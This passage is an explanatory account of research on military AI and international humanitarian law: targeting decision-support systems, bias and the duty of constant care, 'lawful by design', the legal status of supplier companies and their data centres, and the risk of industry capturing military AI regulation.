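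Another difference is that the duty to conduct legal reviews clearly covers autonomous weapons but may not cover targeting software. Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful before using them. The ICRC argues that states should review software that is built into a weapon or influences how they use one.

In practice, the distinction between autonomous weapons and targeting software can disappear. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. In Israel's Habsora ("Gospel") system, people formally authorise the strikes, but reportedly little separates a recommendation from an attack. People also tend to trust automated outputs over their own reasoning (automation bias), so an operator may approve every recommendation without really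 supervising the system.

An agreement that covers only weapons acting without human intervention would leave out systems in which human approval has become a formality.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states:

- They could add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. This would use a decade of expertise, but those talks have a narrow mandate and have avoided focusing on AI as such.
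- They could start a separate process. It would have room for surveillance and human rights, but would take time and might produce rules that contradict those for autonomous weapons.
- They could take no specific approach and rely on broader discussions of military AI. That would be flexible, but the results would probably be too general to reduce particular risks.

The authors thought the evidence could justify any of the three options. They recommended that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, draw on what they have learned about autonomous weapons, and commission more research. That is a cautious conclusion for such a detailed comparison. The November 2026 outcome makes the first option less attractive, since a state that blocks progress on autonomous weapons could block it on software too. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) draws a finer distinction between software that processes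 intelligence and software that recommends targets, and argues for judging particular systems instead of military AI as a whole.

### Bias and the duty of constant care

Bruun's first paper with Blanchard, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun 2024), had dealt with a weakness that both technologies share. They suggested defining bias as systematically skewed performance that makes a system behave differently without justification. They named three main sources: society, how data are processed and algorithms developed, and how people use the system. A program can therefore be biased even if its developers made no technical error.

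In February 2025 SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm on what bias in military AI means for international humanitarian law, with participants from governments, the ICRC, Palantir and OpenAI. The workshop led to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a 25-page report published that August. Bruun and Bo (2025) presented the main findings on the ICRC blog in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*.

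They described two ways in which bias can kill civilians. Software may mistake them for a threat, or it may fail to notice them at all. Their examples were prepaid phone cards, which a program might treat as a sign of enemy membership although migrant workers also use them, and people in wheelchairs, whom a program might overlook because its training data contained too few of them. Both examples are hypothetical. Joined together and filled out with a few invented details, they show where each rule of IHL applies:

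1. **Training data: constant care.** Developers train a program on the phone records of known fighters, many of whom used prepaid cards. The data includes hardly any migrant workers. IHL requires the parties to a conflict to take constant care to spare civilians in their military operations, and Bruun and Bo argue that this means considering the whole civilian population in its diversity.
2. **Identification: distinction.** The program links the cards to enemy membership and lists a migrant worker as a possible target. He is a civilian, so nobody may aim an attack at him.
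3. **Checking: precautions.** An officer must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The list is long, and the officer accepts the program's score without asking what it is based on.
4. **Estimating civilian harm: proportionality.** A second program, trained on too few images of wheelchair users, misses a woman in a wheelchair beside the building. The officer therefore weighs the expected military advantage against too low an estimate of civilian harm.
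5. **The strike.** The officer approves the attack, which kills them both.

The officer did not mean to attack a civilian, so a breach of distinction might be hard to establish. The failure to check is easier to criticise, which helps explain why Bruun and Bo emphasise precautions most. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, a peer-reviewed article on decision-support systems, similarly argues that attackers must fully meet their duties of constant care and precaution before and during any assessment of proportionality.

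It is less certain how much the duty of constant care requires of developers. Bruun and Bo wrote that reducing bias may be a legal obligation and not just good practice, but left states and experts to work out the specific requirements. They were also cautious about the rule against adverse distinction, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The rule protects people in the power of a party to a conflict, such as prisoners, and lawyers disagree about whether it also governs the choice of targets.

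At a UN event that SIPRI and Germany hosted in October 2025, Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will welcomed the report but wanted a stronger emphasis on how AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it (Acheson 2025, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*). Bruun and Bo had made the related point that a biased program can produce many flawed recommendations while leaving people less time to catch them.

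Bruun and Bo did not think anyone could remove bias altogether. More representative data would help, but to collect it an army would have to put the local population under more surveillance, leaving them less privacy. For decision-support systems, they recommended several layers of human checking. They would limit autonomous weapons to attacks that do not depend on judging human behaviour, such as those on clearly identifiable military objects where there are no civilians, because users may have no chance to check the weapon's choices after launch.

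## Work on the companies that build military AI, 2026

In 2025 Bruun and Bo left open how much the law requires of people who develop military AI. Many of these developers work for private companies, which became Bruun's main subject in 2026. Between May and November she published three pieces on them, each with a different co-author, and SIPRI named her as the contact for a closed meeting on the same subject.

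Her title also changed from researcher to senior researcher. SIPRI's programme page and the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium use the older title, but her ICRC contributor page, which includes her May 2026 post, uses the newer one. SIPRI (2026) also used the newer title in its own news in November. No source gives the date of the promotion.

### The suppliers, REAIM and the UN

In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) list several kinds of company that supply military AI: established arms manufacturers ("legacy primes"), defence start-ups, newer large contractors ("neo-primes"), big technology companies and providers of general-purpose AI models. *When algorithms go to war*, a study of military contracts by the campaign groups PAX and Privacy International, counts Anduril and Palantir as neo-primes. It also covers firms further from the battlefield,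 such as Nvidia, which makes chips, and Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud services and software. Such firms may know little about which attacks their products helped to prepare.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is one of the two main places where states discuss military AI as a whole, both separate from the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. It is a series of international summits that began in 2023 and is open to companies, academics and civil society as well as states. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Beforehand, the Spanish, South Korean and Dutch governments held five regional consultations with France, Kenya and Pakistan, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). SIPRI reported that two of Bruun's colleagues, Boulanin and Blanchard, spoke at the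 summit. The summit's outcome document urged states to strengthen their links with industry when they put principles of responsible use into practice.

The second place is the UN General Assembly, which in 2024 asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI from states, industry and others. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on 30 October 2026 that provides for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Blanchard and Bruun describe both processes in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). States have not agreed on what they want to achieve in either process, and the Geneva dialogues are supposed to take up that question. In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun warned that discussions this broad would probably produce results too general to reduce specific risks.

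### May: what "lawful by design" can mean

Many states now agree that they must consider IHL while a system is still being designed. Bruun and Goussac link this to the phrase "responsible by design", which the Global Commission on REAIM brought into the debate. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at the 2023 summit, and the commission published its final report, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025. The phrase "lawful by design" reflects the idea that responsible design includes lawfulness.

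Bruun and Goussac list choices companies make that affect compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), including score thresholds, the training data, the degree of autonomy and whether testing matches the conditions of use. Suppose a program scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be fighters. If the company sets the threshold at 70 rather than 90, the program will list more fighters but also more civilians. IHL does not specify a correct threshold. But an officer who does not know what the threshold is, or that there is one, cannot judge how much checking the list needs.

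What a state should actually ask for is much less clear. Bruun and Goussac found at least three readings of "lawful by design" in existing proposals:

- Engineers could write legal rules into the software. One example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a component meant to block a robot's action if it would break the rules.
- States could carry out legal reviews and risk assessments during design, instead of waiting for a finished product.
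- States could hold companies to common standards, as a UNIDIR initiative envisages.

The first of these faces the difficulty of putting numbers on civilian lives and military gains, a problem raised at the 2022 Stockholm workshop. The other two look more practical and leave more of the work to people.

Bruun and Goussac support designing for compliance, but they worry that a government will come to trust its supplier to ensure compliance. They give three reasons for caution.

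Companies may not know international humanitarian law (IHL) well enough. Bruun and Goussac reported that references to IHL were largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. Some firms, among them Thales, Microsoft, Palantir and Helsing, present themselves as "responsible" or "ethical" without mentioning IHL as part of that. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because a company can employ lawyers without advertising for them, and both Palantir and OpenAI sent people to SIPRI's 2025 workshop on bias and IHL. Bruun and Goussac wrote only that companies "do not appear to invest" in the expertise. They expected that government demand might change this, though perhaps not at small start-ups.

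Their next reason is that **nobody can build compliance into a product**. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the system, how people use it and the circumstances. A program with firm built-in limits can still contribute to a violation if a military uses it in a setting it was not designed for, or gives it to staff who do not understand its weaknesses. In the example above, a cut-off of 90 that worked tolerably among soldiers in a desert might list many civilians in a city.

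International humanitarian law (IHL) applies primarily to states, so a government that buys a system must still follow the law, whatever the supplier promised. Bruun and Goussac concluded that states must be able to check suppliers' claims for themselves. They suggested legal reviews, independent testing done in-house or by a trusted third party, and contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose information relevant to IHL. They also thought states might have to translate their legal obligations into guidance that companies can use.

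The last suggestion is close to what Goussac and Boulanin had recommended in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, which SIPRI published in February 2026. They wanted states to adapt their buying procedures to their commitments on military AI and to publish clear expectations for suppliers. Early guidance matters because a defence ministry that explains its legal requirements only when the product arrives may have to choose between an expensive redesign and fielding something that might not comply.

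The reason about state responsibility seems the strongest of the three, because it holds even if companies hire excellent lawyers and build excellent software. A state that relied on a supplier's assurances would still be responsible for a strike that went wrong, and might be unable to explain it. Bargaining power is the harder problem. A large military can demand test data and refuse to buy without them, but a small one may have no laboratory of its own and little leverage over the supplier. The only solution the May post offers small militaries is the trusted third party.

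### September: the Stockholm dialogue

On 9–10 September 2026 SIPRI held a closed meeting in Stockholm on how states and companies can work together so that militaries develop and use AI lawfully. According to SIPRI (2026), the participants came from defence and foreign ministries, universities, industry, and organisations including the ICRC, NATO and UNIDIR. They compared how governments and companies deal with each other during design and procurement, and how much governments and companies discuss IHL in those dealings. They also discussed how to build legal compliance into the process.

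The meeting is part of a SIPRI project on how developers and states should consider IHL at the design stage. The project is meant to produce recommendations for states on turning legal commitments into norms, standards and guidance for industry. In May, Bruun and Goussac had suggested that states might have to translate legal commitments in this way.

SIPRI did not name the companies or report what anyone said. Officials and suppliers probably speak more candidly about contracts in private, but outsiders then cannot tell which firms influenced the discussion. That is a modest drawback for a research meeting, which makes no rules, but it would be a bigger one if governments held their own consultations the same way.

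### October: when is a company a target, and when is it liable?

The May post dealt with companies as suppliers to a state that has to obey the law. In October, SIPRI published Bruun and Bo's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), which examines how the law applies to the companies themselves. It addresses three common questions about IHL and industry: when companies that provide or support military AI become lawful targets, what responsibilities they have, and when, if ever, they can be held accountable for violations.

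Private firms have armed and serviced militaries for centuries, and lawyers have long written about them. Bruun and Bo gave two reasons why AI makes the subject more pressing. Suppliers must constantly monitor and update many AI products while they are in use, and militaries that do not fully understand what they have bought will rely on the supplier's advice during operations. Both kinds of support bring the company closer to the fighting. They acknowledged that the publicly reported cases, from Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, are still few, so their argument is partly a forecast.

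They illustrate the question about targets with a series of Iranian strikes in early 2026 on data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The American company Amazon Web Services ran these centres, which provided a wide range of civilian services. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States had made such centres dual-use, meaning they served its military as well as civilians.

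Whether a strike of this kind is lawful depends on several separate questions. The steps below apply the general rules of IHL and are not Bruun and Bo's own analysis.

1. **Does the building contribute to military action?** A data centre is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Running an army's targeting software would very likely count. Storing a ministry's pension records would not. American ownership is not enough, and neither is a contract that Amazon performs for the US military from some other building.
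2. **Would destroying it bring a definite military advantage at that moment?** This condition is easy to overlook. Cloud providers often keep copies of data in several places and can move work between them. If the military's programs would be running again elsewhere within minutes, the attacker might gain very little.
3. **Is the civilian harm excessive?** The attacker has to count the technicians and guards who may die and the damage to civilian property nearby. Hospitals and banks may also lose services they depend on. Lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must take such indirect effects into account, and with a data centre the indirect effects may be most of the harm.
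4. **Has the attacker taken feasible precautions?** Verifying the target is difficult here because the outside of a data centre reveals almost nothing about whose programs are running inside.

To justify the strikes, Iran would need information about the particular sites, not just a general assertion that American data centres help the American military. Civilian reliance on the centres does not by itself make the strikes unlawful. The public cannot easily find out what the servers were doing, so outsiders are in roughly the same position as after the Baghouz strike.

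The defending side also has a duty, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) draws attention to peacetime choices about where to put data centres and how well to protect them, since these may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. One way to reduce that danger would be to serve military and civilian customers from separate buildings, but militaries would lose some of the convenience and savings for which they use commercial clouds.

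Even if a company's data centre is a lawful target, the people who work there remain civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance that the ICRC issued in 2009 treats designing and producing weapons as generally too remote from the harm to count as direct participation, unless the work is an integral part of a specific military operation. An engineer who trained a targeting model a year ago is therefore not a lawful target, but one who sits with a targeting team and adjusts the program during an attack might well be. An engineer in another country who sends out a correction that the military uses that night falls between these two cases. Bruun and Bo's forecast of constant updates matters most for engineers like this, who may not realise that their protection is in question.

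The law on accountability is less developed. The 2022 report that Bruun wrote with Bo and Boulanin left out the liability of companies. The International Criminal Court can try people but not corporations. An executive could in principle face charges for assisting a war crime, but the court's statute requires that the person acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A supplier who only wanted to fulfil a contract would probably not meet that requirement. National courts may apply other tests, and some countries can prosecute companies.

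Under these rules, a company's building can become a target because of what a customer does on its servers, perhaps without the company knowing, but it is far harder to hold the company's managers criminally responsible for that customer's actions. O'Grady (2026) considers in *In the Line of Fire* that technology companies face growing risks of both kinds in conflict zones. Bruun and Bo thought it essential that companies understand their position, especially the many newcomers to the arms market dealing with IHL for the first time.

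### November: regulatory capture

Companies can also affect the law while states are still deciding what the rules should be. On 26 November 2026, Blanchard and Bruun warned of regulatory capture, in which industry gains undue influence over the policies, norms and standards meant to govern it. They did not want to keep companies out. States have good reasons to invite them, since companies develop and maintain much of the technology and can tell diplomats whether a proposed rule is workable.

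The essay draws on a SIPRI report, *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry: Actors, Influence and Policymaking*. Blanchard and Bruun introduced it as a new SIPRI report without naming its authors, so it is unclear whether either of them wrote it. According to SIPRI, they presented the subject at the UN in New York on 19 October, at an event SIPRI organised with Germany's mission. The head of the ICRC's arms unit, a British official and a Kenyan brigadier responded. Earlier in the year, SIPRI published a backgrounder with almost the same title, which gave policymakers and researchers an overview of the industry's products, actors and relationships.

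Governments have welcomed industry's views but insisted that decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states". Blanchard and Bruun replied that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. In their view, states need to deal with industry from a position of "informed authority", which includes being able to set the terms on which companies take part.

In a hypothetical case, diplomats are considering a rule that would require targeting software to show an officer the main reasons for each recommendation. A company's expert tells them that this is technically impossible. That may be true, or true only of the company's own product, or the feature may just be expensive. If none of the governments has tested such software, the diplomats will probably drop the rule. The company will then in effect have made the decision, even though only states voted and no one broke any procedure.

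Bruun and Goussac had found the same weakness in procurement, where a ministry that cannot test a product has to rely on the seller's claims. The independent testing they recommended in May would also give diplomats evidence to compare with a company's claims about what is feasible. Other common safeguards against capture include independent review of draft rules and stronger watchdogs. These are easier to arrange within one country than in REAIM or the General Assembly, where there is no regulator to strengthen and delegations differ widely in expertise.

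Outside the military field, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. That makes capture of the military talks plausible, but does not show that it has happened. Companies may find the talks easiest to influence now, even though there is arguably little to capture until states agree on what they want. A company that helps decide which problems the 2027 and 2028 dialogues discuss, and in what terms, would have less need to fight over the wording of a rule later.

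UNIDIR puts more weight on what closer involvement could achieve. Like Bruun and Goussac, Khotcholava (2026) starts from the fact that companies' choices shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, she concludes that states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour. There is a good practical case for one, because a start-up that sells to ten governments could work to a single set of expectations, and a small state could adopt standards it has no staff to write.

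Bruun's position is compatible with this, since the SIPRI project also aims at norms and standards for industry. Any disagreement is about what a framework can be trusted to do. Bruun and Goussac want states to verify suppliers' claims, and a company that signed a respected framework would still only be claiming to comply with it. If ministries took the signature as proof of compliance, the framework would encourage the over-reliance that Bruun and Goussac warned about in May. It would be more useful if it required companies to give governments the test results and design information they need to check compliance themselves.
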